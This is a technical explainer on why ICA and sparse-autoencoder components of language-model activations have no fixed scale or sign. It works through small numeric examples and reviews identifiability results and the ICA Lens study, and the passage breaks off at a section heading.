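# Scale and sign of the components that independent component analysis and sparse dictionaries extract from neural activations

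## What are the scale and sign of a component?

An artificial neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, or vector, called an activation, for each position in the input. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, that have 512 entries each. The entries have no labels, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, try to break activations into components that they can name and test. A component is a direction in the space of activations together with a strength, which is a number for how much of that direction a given input has. The component's scale is the unit of that number, and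 its sign determines which of two opposite directions counts as positive. The activation does not determine either the scale or the sign.

### Activations as sums

Single neurons, the individual entries of the vector, make poor components because they often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recounts. Much current work starts instead from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction. Under this hypothesis, when concepts occur together, their vectors add. The hypothesis also equates the intensity of a concept with the scale of its vector, which is why the size of a component is of interest.

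Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) ran a simple test of the first claim in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They passed three generated pictures through an image network: an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. The sum of the first two activations came close to the third. Across ten such cases, the match was significantly better than their baseline in the network's activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). Ten cases are weak evidence for a general law. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores lengths, so the test provides evidence about addition but little about intensity.

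Nor does everything in a network fit the hypothesis. *Open Problems* cites work showing that its strong form, on which every concept has a linear representation, is false for some models. It also reports what happened when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with sums drawn from a dictionary of 16 million directions: the model's loss rose to that of a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute. The usual model of an activation therefore carries a remainder:

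x = As + noise, or, written out, x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + noise

"Noise" is a loose term for the remainder, since part of it is predictable from the activation. The sum usually also includes a constant offset, which the examples below set to zero.

The vector a₁ is the first component's write direction, which is what the component adds to the activation when its strength, s₁, is 1. The component's contribution is the product s₁a₁. Computing the strength from an activation requires a second vector, the read direction. The inner product of the read direction and the activation (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) is the strength before any threshold. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) also distinguishes between read and write directions. Cunningham and colleagues made the two directions equal by design, partly to avoid having to decide which one is the direction of the feature.

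Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for directions whose strengths are statistically independent of one another and non-Gaussian (not distributed as a bell curve). Standard ICA returns at most as many components as the activation has dimensions. If its assumptions hold, these components are unique except for their order, scale and sign.

Sparse dictionary learning looks for write directions, called atoms, such that each activation can be built from a few of them. The dictionary is usually overcomplete, with more atoms than dimensions, because many researchers suspect that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

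A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network whose encoder computes the strengths, most of them zero, and whose decoder adds up the atoms to rebuild the activation. SAEs are recent, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces them to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning.

### A worked example in two dimensions

In a two-dimensional example, the atoms are a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1), and the three noiseless data points are P = (6, 0), Q = (2, 2) and R = (3, 1). P is six times the first atom, Q is twice the second, and R is twice the first plus the second. The read directions are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and their dot products with R give its coefficients, 3 − 1 = 2 and 1. The first read direction is not parallel to the first atom, its write direction, because it has to cancel the second atom's contribution.

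Now double the first atom and halve its strengths. After that, flip both atoms and all their strengths.

| Description | Atoms | Strengths on P | Strengths on Q | Strengths on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 6, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 1 |
| First atom doubled | (2, 0) and (1, 1) | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Both atoms then flipped | (−2, 0) and (−1, −1) | −3, 0 | 0, −2 | −1, −1 |

In every row, the contributions to R are (2, 0) and (1, 1), which add up to (3, 1). Every row also gives the correct P and Q. Every non-zero strength in the last row differs from its counterpart in the first, but the zeros are in the same places in all three rows, so the three descriptions agree on which components take part in which data point. Noise in the data would not help to choose between them, because the remainder is the same in each.

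For any nonzero number c, s₁a₁ = (s₁/c)(c a₁), and a negative c flips the component's sign. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) state this identity for SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. For ICA, Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, calls this freedom unavoidable and "built into the model". Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, likens ICA to finding a and b from their product alone. ICA uses the statistics of the data to resolve most of this ambiguity, but they do not determine the scale or sign.

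Practitioners carry out the same operation on real SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of how SAEs vary between training runs, rescales the decoder's atoms to a standard length after training and adjusts the encoder's scale to compensate. The paper notes that this leaves the SAE's output unchanged. The rescaling does change the strength associated with any atom whose length changed.

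### Three questions about a reported strength

When a paper reports that a component has strength 2 on some input, the 2 has a unit only if someone has chosen a convention for the component's scale. ICA customarily gives every component's strength a variance of 1, because the data cannot determine the variances, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) explains. Shlens describes that scale as arbitrary and picks it because it simplifies the computation. SAE researchers more often give every atom a length of 1. They also need some such rule for training when the SAE has a penalty on the size of its strengths. *Aligned Training* (2026) points out that the SAE could otherwise make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the atoms, without reconstructing the activation any better.

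The two conventions can rank components differently on the same data. With atoms of length 1, the strengths on R are 2 for the first component and about 1.41 for the second. The unit-variance convention divides each component's strengths by their standard deviation over P, Q and R, which is about 2.49 for the first component and 0.82 for the second. The strengths on R become 0.80 and 1.22, so the second component is now the stronger one.

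Even when a convention fixes an atom's length and sign, the data may not determine its strength. Suppose the atom (1, 0) keeps its length of 1 and its sign but is paired with (3, 1) instead of (1, 1). P is still six times (1, 0), R is now exactly the new atom, and Q is twice the new atom minus four times (1, 0). This dictionary also rebuilds the data perfectly with four non-zero strengths, but the strength of (1, 0) has changed from 2 to 0 on R and from 0 to −4 on Q. A ban on negative strengths would rule out the second dictionary, and a few more data points might too, but the ban is an added assumption that does not follow from any rule about units.

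In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data agree, within a tolerance, on both atoms and strengths, up to reordering and sign flips. They prove that agreement on the atoms is not enough. For some dictionaries with atoms of standard length, given any sparse continuous encoder, there is another encoder that reconstructs the activations equally accurately but activates different atoms on a non-negligible share of inputs. The proof shows that such dictionaries exist, but not how often training produces one.

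*A Pseudo-Euclidean Iteration for Optimal Recovery in Noisy ICA* (2015) also points out that when the model contains noise, the lengths of the write directions are no longer fully defined, even under unit variance. Suppose a component's contribution has variance 3 along its direction, and Gaussian noise adds a variance of 1 along the same line. The unit-variance convention then allows a write direction of length √3, about 1.73, if the analyst counts the noise separately, or length 2 if the analyst counts it as part of the component.

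Another question is whether the value matches anything real in the network. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) call representations statistically identifiable if training yields the same ones every time, up to some simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if they also match an unobserved ground truth. Statistical identifiability can be measured by comparing two training runs, but assessing structural identifiability requires access to the ground truth or assumptions about how the data arose. Disagreement between runs counts against both, because conflicting answers cannot both match the same truth. Agreement does not establish structural identifiability, because both runs could make the same mistake.

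The later layers of the network also cannot determine a component's scale. They receive the whole activation, which includes each component's contribution, but they do not receive its strength separately, so their behaviour cannot favour one row of the table over another. A true scale has to refer to something outside the sum, such as the intensity of a concept in the text or a signal of known size that a researcher has added. Signal processing sometimes has such a reference. *Gradient Algorithms for Complex Non-Gaussian Independent Component/Vector Extraction, Question of Convergence* (2018) describes fixing the scale of a source by its image on the first sensor, where the physical meaning of the numbers is often known. The entries of a language model's activation have no such physical unit.

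### What depends on the answers

Saying that one component is more active than another on the same input is meaningless without a stated convention for scale and sign. Comparing the lengths of their contributions is better, because rescaling and flipping don't change them. For R, the lengths are 2 and 1.41 in every row of the table. They still don't divide the activation into shares, because the two atoms overlap. The squares of the two lengths add up to 6, while the squared length of R is 10. Comparing the same component across inputs is safer still. The first component is three times as strong on P as on R in all three rows.

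The threshold for a component depends on the component's scale and sign. If the first component counts as present when its coefficient is above 1.5, R passes in the original description but fails after the doubling, and nothing passes after the flip. Multiplying an atom by c therefore requires dividing its threshold by c, and reversing the inequality if c is negative.

Mistakes about scale or sign do the most damage in interventions, which change what the network goes on to compute. Adding one unit of the first component to R gives (4, 1) in the original description, (5, 1) after the doubling and (1, 1) after the flip. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn that a unit coefficient in two dictionaries "need not be an equal intervention", and ask researchers to record how they translate the strength of an intervention into activation space. Some edits avoid the problem. Cunningham and colleagues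 ran a model on one sentence, saved the strengths, and then edited the activations of a second sentence. For each chosen component, they subtracted the current strength from the saved one, multiplied the difference by the atom, and added the product to the activations. A change of unit or sign cancels in that product, but not when a researcher adds a fixed amount, such as 5 units, or compares the same amount across two dictionaries.

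A component's label depends on its sign but not its scale. Liu and Han's annotators look at inputs on both the positive and negative sides of an ICA component when needed, since either side may show what the component tracks. ICA does not determine which side is positive. Nelson and colleagues, in the paper on representation learning, give the example of an object's horizontal position in a scene, which a component could represent from left to right or from right to left. The label "higher means further right" may be correct for one run but wrong for a second run that returns the same component with its sign flipped. An analyst can reuse the label only if they stored the write direction with it and check that the new write direction points the same way.

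## What does independent component analysis determine?

Whether ICA's components are unique, apart from their order, scale and sign, depends on three conditions. ICA researchers call the strengths "sources" and the matrix A, whose columns are the write directions, the "mixing matrix". The basic theory applies when there is no noise and the activation has exactly as many components as entries.

### The uniqueness theorem

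Suppose that x = As + μ, where μ is a constant offset. The matrix A must be invertible, and the strengths must be independent, with none constant and at most one Gaussian. Independence means that knowing some of the strengths gives no information about the others, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation.

Suppose a second analyst describes the same data as x = A′s′ + μ′, again with an invertible matrix and independent, non-constant strengths. Then the columns of A′ are the columns of A, possibly reordered, each multiplied by a non-zero number. Each strength in s′ is the matching strength in s divided by that number, apart from a constant shift. If both analysts give every strength a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the number can only be 1 or −1. Forré proves this theorem and credits it to a 1994 paper by Pierre Comon. The theorem concerns the full probability distribution of the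 data, which a finite sample only approximates.

The proof compares the two sets of write directions. Its main step is a 1973 result by Kagan, Linnik and Rao: if a column of A′ is not parallel to any column of A, its strength must be Gaussian. Every non-Gaussian component in the second description therefore lies on the same line as a component in the first, and vice versa, so the non-Gaussian components pair off. If there are no Gaussian components, this finishes the proof. If there is one, each description has one column left over. If these two columns were not parallel, the leftover Gaussian strength in s′ would contribute to at least two of the strengths in s, which then could not be independent.

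A small example shows what independence adds to zero correlation. Let s₁ and s₂ be two fair coin flips, each worth 1 or −1, and turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Like the coin flips, u and v are uncorrelated and have variance 1. But they are not independent, because v is 0 whenever u is ±√2 and is never 0 when u is 0. Requiring independence therefore rules out the turned axes.

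If the two strengths are Gaussian with variance 1, their joint density depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin, which a rotation does not change. So u and v are also independent Gaussians, whether the rotation is by 45 degrees or any other angle, and the analyst cannot recover the original axes from the data. In a larger model, this ambiguity affects only the Gaussian components. The pairing step in Forré's proof works for any number of Gaussian components, so the data still determine the lines on which the non-Gaussian write directions lie.

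### From the data to a rotation

Shlens explains the usual algorithm by factoring the mixing matrix A as UΣVᵀ, the product of a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. If the strengths are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the covariance matrix of the data is UΣ²Uᵀ, which does not depend on V. An analyst can therefore compute U and Σ from the covariance, but can find V only by assuming that the strengths are independent.

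In practice, the analyst first centres the data by subtracting the mean, then whitens them by multiplying by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. After whitening, the data have variance 1 in every direction, and the write directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The analyst then only has to find a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. For activations with 512 entries, like those of Pythia-70M, whitening reduces the number of unknowns from 262,144 to 130,816.

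If the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1) from before have independent strengths of variance 1, the first entry of the data has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Whitening turns the atoms into (2, −1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, which are perpendicular and have length 1. Rotating this pair by any angle would leave the covariance of the whitened data unchanged, so the analyst has to find the direction (2, −1)/√5 by other means. For the original data, this direction gives the read direction (1, −1), as before.

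To find the angle, the algorithm takes a unit vector w, computes y = w·x for each whitened data point, and scores how far the distribution of y is from a Gaussian. Sums of independent variables tend to be more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian directions are good candidates for components. One score is excess kurtosis, which for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian. If y mixes two strengths with weights w₁ and w₂, its excess kurtosis is w₁⁴k₁ + w₂⁴k₂, where k₁ and k₂ are the excess kurtoses of the strengths. With k₁ = k₂ = 3, the score is 3 when w points along a component and 1.5 when w is halfway between the two. Forré proves that the absolute value of this score is largest only along components or their negatives. However, a non-Gaussian strength can have an excess kurtosis of 0. The algorithm can't use this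 score to find such a strength, even though the uniqueness theorem still applies.

Another common score is the average of log cosh y. For large y, log cosh y grows roughly like |y|, so a few extreme inputs affect this average less than they affect the average of y⁴. For the coin flips, the average is about 0.434 along a component and 0.389 at 45 degrees. A Gaussian with variance 1 gives 0.375, so the component is again the less Gaussian of the two directions.

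Wei (2014), in *A study of the fixed points and spurious solutions*, analyses FastICA, a popular algorithm that can use either score. Its one-at-a-time version starts from an arbitrary w and updates it until its line stops moving. This search can fail even when the theorem's conditions hold. Wei finds that when some strengths have certain lopsided distributions with two humps, FastICA with log-cosh can settle on a direction that is not a component, whereas the kurtosis version does not have this problem. FastICA can also stop too early if it starts near a direction where the updates are very small, so Wei recommends a strict stopping rule. Forré gives an example in which a different algorithm, which fits the strengths to an assumed probability density, can stop at 45 degrees between two components even when that density is exactly right. Disagreement between two ICA runs therefore does not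 prove that the data lack a unique set of components, since one of the searches may have failed.

### Two ways to choose a unit

Whitening gives the write directions length 1 only because the analyst has assumed that the strengths have variance 1, which no data could contradict. The resulting unit depends on which inputs the analyst collects. For example, a component might add the same vector to the activation whenever it is on, and nothing otherwise. If it is on for 1% of inputs, the standard deviation of its strength is about a tenth of the step from off to on, so with unit variance the step is about 10 units. If the analyst collects text where it is on for only 0.01% of inputs, the step is about 100 units and the write direction is a tenth as long, even though the network and the component's contribution when it is on are the same.

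Forré compares unit variance with a second convention, which comes from fitting ICA by maximum likelihood. This method assumes a probability density for the strengths y and adjusts the length of each read direction until the strengths match that density as well as possible. If the density is proportional to 1/cosh y, the fitted length makes the average of y·tanh y equal 1, whereas unit variance makes the average of y² equal 1. Forré proves that exactly one positive scale satisfies the tanh condition and notes that it generally differs from the unit-variance scale. The algorithm's stability analysis requires the maximum-likelihood scale, while unit variance suits the steps that use only covariances, such as whitening.

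The two conditions can give very different scales for sparse strengths. Suppose a strength is +a or −a with equal probability on a small fraction p of inputs, and 0 on the rest. Unit variance requires a = 1/√p, while the tanh condition, p·a·tanh a = 1, gives a ≈ 1/p.

| Share of inputs on which the component is active | Size when active, unit variance | Size when active, tanh condition |
|---|---|---|
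| 10% | 3.16 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 |

Under unit variance, the rarer component appears about 3 times as strong as the more common one, and under the tanh condition it appears 10 times as strong. The write directions shrink to compensate, so each component's contribution is the same under both conditions. A different assumed density would give another scale. For example, a density proportional to exp(−y⁴/4) requires the average of y⁴ to be 1.

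Forré also covers LiNGAM, a causal model whose structure determines both scale and sign. LiNGAM treats each observed variable as a weighted sum of the variables that cause it, plus one independent disturbance. The disturbance has a coefficient of 1, so it has the same unit and sign convention as the observed variable. This works only if the observed variables have a causal order without loops. A network computes the entries of an activation in parallel, not from one another, so they have no obvious causal order.

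### Choosing a sign

Kurtosis and log-cosh are even functions of y, so they give y and −y the same score and don't distinguish the direction w from −w. Wei shows that once FastICA has found a component, it can alternate between w and −w at every step, which Wei counts as successful convergence. Wei's formulas imply that when FastICA uses kurtosis, this happens for every component with positive excess kurtosis. The sign it returns can then depend on the starting point and on whether it stops after an odd or an even number of steps.

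An analyst can use the data to choose a component's sign if its strength has a lopsided distribution. The skewness of a strength with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of its cube, so flipping the strength reverses the sign of its skewness. If the skewness is not 0, exactly one of the two signs makes it positive, and repeated runs can consistently choose that sign, given enough data to estimate the skewness reliably. Fitting with an assumed density that has a longer tail on the positive side has a similar effect, because the likelihood will then generally differ between a skewed strength and its mirror image.

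The rule still does not determine which side of a component indicates that a concept is present. A component that is either on or off has positive skewness in the "on" direction only if it is on for fewer than half of the inputs. If it is on for 90% of inputs, the rule makes "off" the positive side. If a concept occurs in 40% of one data set and 60% of another, the rule gives opposite signs for the same component of the same network.

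Other rules based on asymmetry are just as reproducible but can give different answers. Suppose that a component's strength is −4 on one input, +2 on ten, −0.2 on eighty and 0 on nine. The mean is 0 and the cubes add to 15.36, so the skewness is positive and the skewness rule keeps the sign. A rule that makes the most extreme strength positive would flip the sign. One more input with a strength of −4 would make the skewness negative, so the skewness rule can give different signs for two samples from the same source when a few rare inputs dominate the skewness.

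Such rules cannot choose a sign for a component whose strength s is symmetric, because s and −s have the same distribution. The other components do not help either, because the strengths are independent and flipping a symmetric one leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The analyst can still use the write direction, for example by making its largest entry positive. Runs on the same network can reproduce that choice as long as the largest entry is clearly larger than the rest, but the choice has nothing to do with what the component represents. Only information from outside the model, such as a labelled concept or a reference signal, could connect one sign to a meaning.

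### When the data contain noise

Unit variance does not fix a write direction's length when an analyst can count Gaussian variation either as strength or as noise, as the earlier example with the lengths 1.73 and 2 showed. *A Pseudo-Euclidean Iteration for Optimal Recovery in Noisy ICA* concludes that a source's power, meaning the variance of what it contributes, is then ill-defined. Suppose one analyst's strength has variance 1 and another analyst adds Gaussian variation of variance σ² to it. According to Forré, after both standardise their strengths, their write directions differ in length by a factor of √(1 + σ²), and possibly in sign.

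The lines on which the write directions lie are still determined. To see why, take the fourth cumulant, which is the average of y⁴ minus three times the squared variance, for a variable with mean 0. Fourth cumulants of independent variables add up, and a Gaussian's is 0. When an analyst projects the noisy data onto a vector u, the fourth cumulant of the result is therefore a sum over the components alone:

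(a₁·u)⁴κ₁ + (a₂·u)⁴κ₂ + …

Here κ₁ is the fourth cumulant of the first strength. The noise no longer appears, but the scale is still undetermined, because doubling a₁ and halving the strength multiplies the first factor by 16 and divides κ₁ by 16, leaving their product unchanged.

Ordinary whitening no longer works properly because the covariance matrix combines the components with the noise. The noisy-ICA paper instead builds an algorithm on fourth cumulants and tests it on simulated mixtures of 14 sources. With noise, FastICA and JADE, another standard algorithm, remained biased however many samples they had. The new algorithm needed more samples, but with enough it recovered the sources better.

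Even an analyst who knew the mixing matrix perfectly could not recover the strengths exactly, because the noise overlaps with them. A linear read direction can at best maximise the ratio of the variance due to the wanted component to the variance due to everything else. The paper proves that cov(x)⁻¹a does this for a component with write direction a. Rescaling a only rescales the read direction, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The analyst therefore needs only the line along which a lies and the covariance of the data, and does not have to decide how much of the variation is noise.

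Forré shows that the analyst can restore a definite scale by always assigning the Gaussian part of each strength to the noise. Any random variable splits into a part with no Gaussian variation and an independent Gaussian part, and the split is unique apart from a constant shift. Under this rule, if the write directions are linearly independent, unit variance again fixes each one up to its sign. A strength that never falls below some fixed value has no Gaussian part, because adding an independent Gaussian to any variable makes arbitrarily low values possible. The rule restricts only how the analyst describes the data, not which data the model can describe, so it is not evidence that the network itself separates signal from noise in the same way.

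### More components than dimensions

Forré proves that, in an overcomplete model, the data determine the number of components and the lines of their write directions if no two write directions are parallel and the strengths are independent and all non-Gaussian. The result allows for Gaussian noise. But an overcomplete mixing matrix has no left inverse, so no set of read directions can recover the strengths, even without noise.

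For example, take three atoms in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with independent strengths of variance 1. If the activation is (1, 1), the strengths could be 1, 1 and 0, or 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, or any of infinitely many other combinations. The formula cov(x)⁻¹a gives the read directions (2, −1)/3, (−1, 2)/3 and (1, 1)/3, and applying them to the activation gives 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. These are the best linear estimates of the strengths, and they are the same whichever combination produced the activation. Knowing the atoms' exact lengths and signs would not help, because all of these combinations use the same three atoms. Choosing among them requires a nonlinear method and a further assumption, such as a preference for the combination with the fewest non-zero strengths.

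## How has ICA on language models handled scale and sign?

ICA does not determine the scale or sign of each component, so anyone who applies it to a language model has to choose them. Researchers have made these choices differently for word embeddings, which are vectors a model assigns to words regardless of context, than for the activations inside language models.

### Word embeddings and the skewness rule

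Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, ran FastICA with the log-cosh score on 300-dimensional English word embeddings. Whitening gave every component a variance of 1. They flipped the sign of each component with negative skewness, then sorted the components from most to least skewed. *Axis Tour* (2024), a follow-up about the order of the components, uses the same sign rule, even for a comparison set whose components are in random order.

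The rule suits these data because most words score near zero on a component and a few score very high. "Dishes", "meat" and "noodles" stand out on one component, and "cars", "car" and "ferrari" on another. Positive skewness tends to put such words on the positive side, so the analyst can label a component from its highest-scoring words.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also fitted ICA separately to embeddings from seven languages and applied the skewness rule within each. They then matched English components to those of the other languages by correlation across translated words, starting with the highest correlations. Most pairs among the 100 best-matched components had clear positive correlations. If the signs had been random, about half of the true pairs would have correlated negatively, and the matching would have missed them. The rule therefore seems to have oriented many corresponding components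 the same way without using information from the other languages.

They also tested the effect of scale. They multiplied each language's embeddings by a different random matrix, which rotated and rescaled them, and measured how often the best match for an English word was a correct translation. ICA's accuracy fell only from 19.5% to 18.6% on one set of embeddings and stayed at 43.3% on another. On the first set, the accuracy of a supervised method that can only rotate the embeddings fell from 85.0% to 18.7%. ICA was stable because whitening replaces the units of the original entries with a new one. In the English experiment, they drew words in proportion to their frequency, so common words influenced the new unit more than rare ones did.

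For plots and word lists, they also divided each word's score vector by the vector's length. They did this after fitting, so it changed the displayed numbers but not the components.

### The 2023 baseline

Cunningham and colleagues used ICA as a baseline for their SAEs on Pythia-70M. GPT-4 described a component from the text fragments where its strength was highest, and GPT-3.5 used that description to predict the component's strength on other fragments. The component's interpretability score was the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. ICA scored highest of the baselines. SAE features scored far higher than ICA components in the early layers, about the same in layer 4, and slightly higher in the final layer.

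The comparison was slightly uneven because an SAE feature is active only above a threshold, while a baseline direction is active for every value on one side of zero. So the researchers also ran a version of ICA that kept a fixed number of components active on each input, equal to the average number of active features in an SAE. This accounted for only a small part of the difference.

Liu and Han blame the baseline's software, a standard FastICA program that ran on CPUs. They argue that such programs are slow on language-model activations and often fail to converge. In a comment on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, a forum post about the work, one of the 2023 researchers wrote that they had found no working GPU version and had given ICA 10 to 50 times less data than the SAEs. The lack of data is unlikely to be the main problem, because the baseline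 had about 4 million residual-stream activations and Liu and Han obtained usable components from 1 million. Poor convergence is a plausible explanation, but Liu and Han did not repeat the 2023 comparison with their own program.

The components' signs may also have mattered. A correlation does not depend on a component's unit, but flipping its sign changes which fragments have the highest strengths. If the baseline kept the arbitrary signs that FastICA returned, GPT-4 would have received fragments from the less informative side of some components.

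### How ICA Lens fits its components

ICA Lens, Liu and Han's method, covers three models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer they collected one million activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. They fitted the models' token embeddings separately. The procedure for a layer is as follows:

1. Divide each activation by its length, which Liu and Han call row normalisation.
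2. Subtract the mean and whiten the result.
3. Run FastICA with the log-cosh score, updating all components at once and starting with as many components as dimensions.
4. Accept the fit if every component has stopped moving, apart from changes of sign. If some have not, accept it when about 95% have, and mark the rest as unstable.
5. If the fit fails both tests, halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16.

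The rows are normalised because a few tokens have extremely long activation vectors, which can dominate whitening. The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed before any reduction in the number of components.

| Activations per layer | All components settled: raw | All components settled: normalised | With the 95% fallback: raw | With the 95% fallback: normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
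| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, normalisation raised the number that passed from 2 to 8 under the strict test and from 6 to 10 with the fallback. With 100,000 activations, it did not change the counts but reduced the number of iterations. Passing means that the search converged, but a fit to another sample of text might return different components.

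### What a score of 20 means

Liu and Han call a component's strength its score. Whitening gives the scores unit variance over the activations used to fit ICA, so a score of 20 means 20 standard deviations, and at most 1 in 400 of those activations can have a score of 20 or more in either direction. A very large score therefore partly reflects how rarely the component is that active, and is not an absolute measure of anything in the network.

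Row normalisation also removes information about how much of each atom a point contains. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the read direction (1, −1) gives the first atom a strength of 6 on P = (6, 0) and 2 on R = (3, 1). It also gives 2 on a new point, T = (2, 0), which contains only the first atom. Once each point is divided by its length, the strengths become 1 for P, 0.63 for R and 1 for T. P and T are now identical, although P had three times as much of the first atom. R and T had the same amount of it but now get different strengths, because the second atom makes R longer. Centring and whitening cannot undo this, because they apply the same transformation to every point.

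To convert a score back to a contribution in the network's own units, the analyst therefore needs the original length of the activation:

contribution = length of the activation × score × write direction

Suppose a write direction has length 0.02 and the score is −20. The component then contributes a vector of length 0.4 to the normalised activation, pointing opposite to the write direction. If the original activation had length 60, the contribution to it has length 24. For a token whose activation had length 600, the same score gives a contribution of length 240. These lengths are invented, but 0.02 is realistic. In a full fit to GPT-2 Small, the squared lengths of the 768 write directions sum to at most 1, so their root-mean-square length is at most 0.036.

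Comparing one component's scores across inputs, which is safe for ordinary strengths, can therefore mislead after row normalisation. A token with half the score of another can receive a larger contribution if its activation is more than twice as long. Row normalisation also loses the stability that Yamagiwa and colleagues found under random matrices, because stretching one axis of the activation space lengthens some activations more than others, which makes the fit depend on the original coordinates.

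Liu and Han acknowledge that they lose the lengths, but cite their later results as evidence that the components are still useful. They list the geometry of activations after normalisation among the open questions on the project's *Future projects* page.

### Two sides of one component

The fitting procedure has no step that chooses a sign. Its convergence check has to ignore signs, because the standard log-cosh update, like the kurtosis update, reverses a sparse component's vector at every step. Suppose a component's score y is 10 or −10, with equal probability, on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Before restoring the vector's length, the log-cosh update multiplies the vector by the average of y·tanh y minus the average of 1 − tanh² y. This factor is 0.10 − 0.99 = −0.89.

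Liu and Han deal with the arbitrary signs when they interpret the components. They rank the components on a token by absolute score, so a score of −20 comes before a score of 15. Annotators label the positive and negative sides of a component separately, and when a pattern is unclear they also look at examples from the middle of the range.

Component 192 in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small is labeled "After", and the label describes its negative side. An analyst who looked only at the highest scores would miss the component's link to that word. On "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball", the score is −22.7, the largest in absolute value of any component on that token. Replacing "after" with "through" changes the score at that position to +1.5. In another sentence, the score is −22.4 on "after" and −1.0 on "when" in the same position.

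The skewness rule would probably flip this component. Its excess kurtosis of 298 indicates that a few extreme scores dominate its distribution, and the examples suggest that those scores are negative. Flipping it would give "after" a score of about +22. Liu and Han's approach also works when skewness is close to zero, provided that the side is recorded with each label. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, the documentation for the released Gemma components, also warns that component numbers apply only to one layer of one fit.

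A negative score does not necessarily indicate an opposite concept. The method subtracts the mean before fitting, so a score of zero means the component is at its average level, not that it is absent. If a component is on for 40% of inputs and off for the rest, its score is about 1.22 when on and −0.82 when off, so a negative score means only that the component is off.

### Do the components mean anything?

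Liu and Han first checked whether ICA had found unusually non-Gaussian directions. They projected the normalised activations onto ICA's read directions, the atoms of public SAEs and 32,768 random directions per layer, and computed the excess kurtosis of each projection. In all three models, the projections onto random directions were close to Gaussian, those onto SAE atoms had higher kurtosis, and those onto ICA directions had the highest. Rescaling or flipping a direction does not change its excess kurtosis, so this comparison does not require a convention for scale or sign.

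The result mainly confirms that ICA's search for non-Gaussian directions worked, since SAEs do not search for them. The comparison also puts SAEs at a disadvantage because their atoms are write directions. Projecting activations onto an atom mixes in contributions from overlapping atoms, which tends to make the projection more Gaussian, whereas ICA's read directions cancel those contributions.

To gather evidence about meaning, the researchers drew 50 converged components at random from each model and labelled the side of each component that had the strongest example. Of the 150 components, 142 received a usable label and 127 a high-confidence one. A second expert then tested the 127 labels with new sentences, some that should activate the component and some that should not. This expert judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported, and rejected none. The sentence pairs for "After" show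 that such labels can be used to make correct predictions about new text. However, the second expert knew the label before writing the sentences, and the researchers did not put random directions or SAE features through the same process. The audit also provides little evidence about the 150 opposite sides.

Components with high kurtosis seem to be easier to label. The researchers measured how many tokens of context, counting back from the target, the model needed before a component's score was again among the 15 largest in absolute value and had its original sign. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer tokens, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Many of them respond to a single word or short phrase, which is easy to recognise in a list of examples.

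Two benchmark tests measured whether the components are useful for specific tasks. The first trained a classifier to recognise a class of text, such as world news, from only a few components. Liu and Han split each ICA score s into two non-negative features, max(s, 0) and max(−s, 0), so flipping a component's sign only swaps its two features. Averaged over eight data sets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and better than principal component analysis, which chooses directions by variance. The benchmark selects features by how well their average values separate the classes. If it uses the raw difference between averages, the scale chosen for each component also affects which features it selects.

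The second test zeroed the features most associated with a class and measured how much this disrupted a classifier for that class compared with classifiers for other classes. ICA did better than the public SAEs when the test zeroed a small or moderate number of features, but with larger numbers the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it. Liu and Han caution that this benchmark is sensitive to its settings. Also, zeroing an SAE feature turns it off, whereas zeroing an ICA score moves the component to its corpus average.

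## What does sparsity determine in a dictionary?

Overcomplete ICA can determine the line each atom lies on but not the strengths. Instead of independence, sparse dictionary learning assumes that each activation uses only a few atoms. Under the right conditions, this assumption determines the strengths too, but it cannot determine a component's scale or sign, because multiplying all of the component's strengths by −3 does not change which of them are zero.

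### Two measures of sparsity

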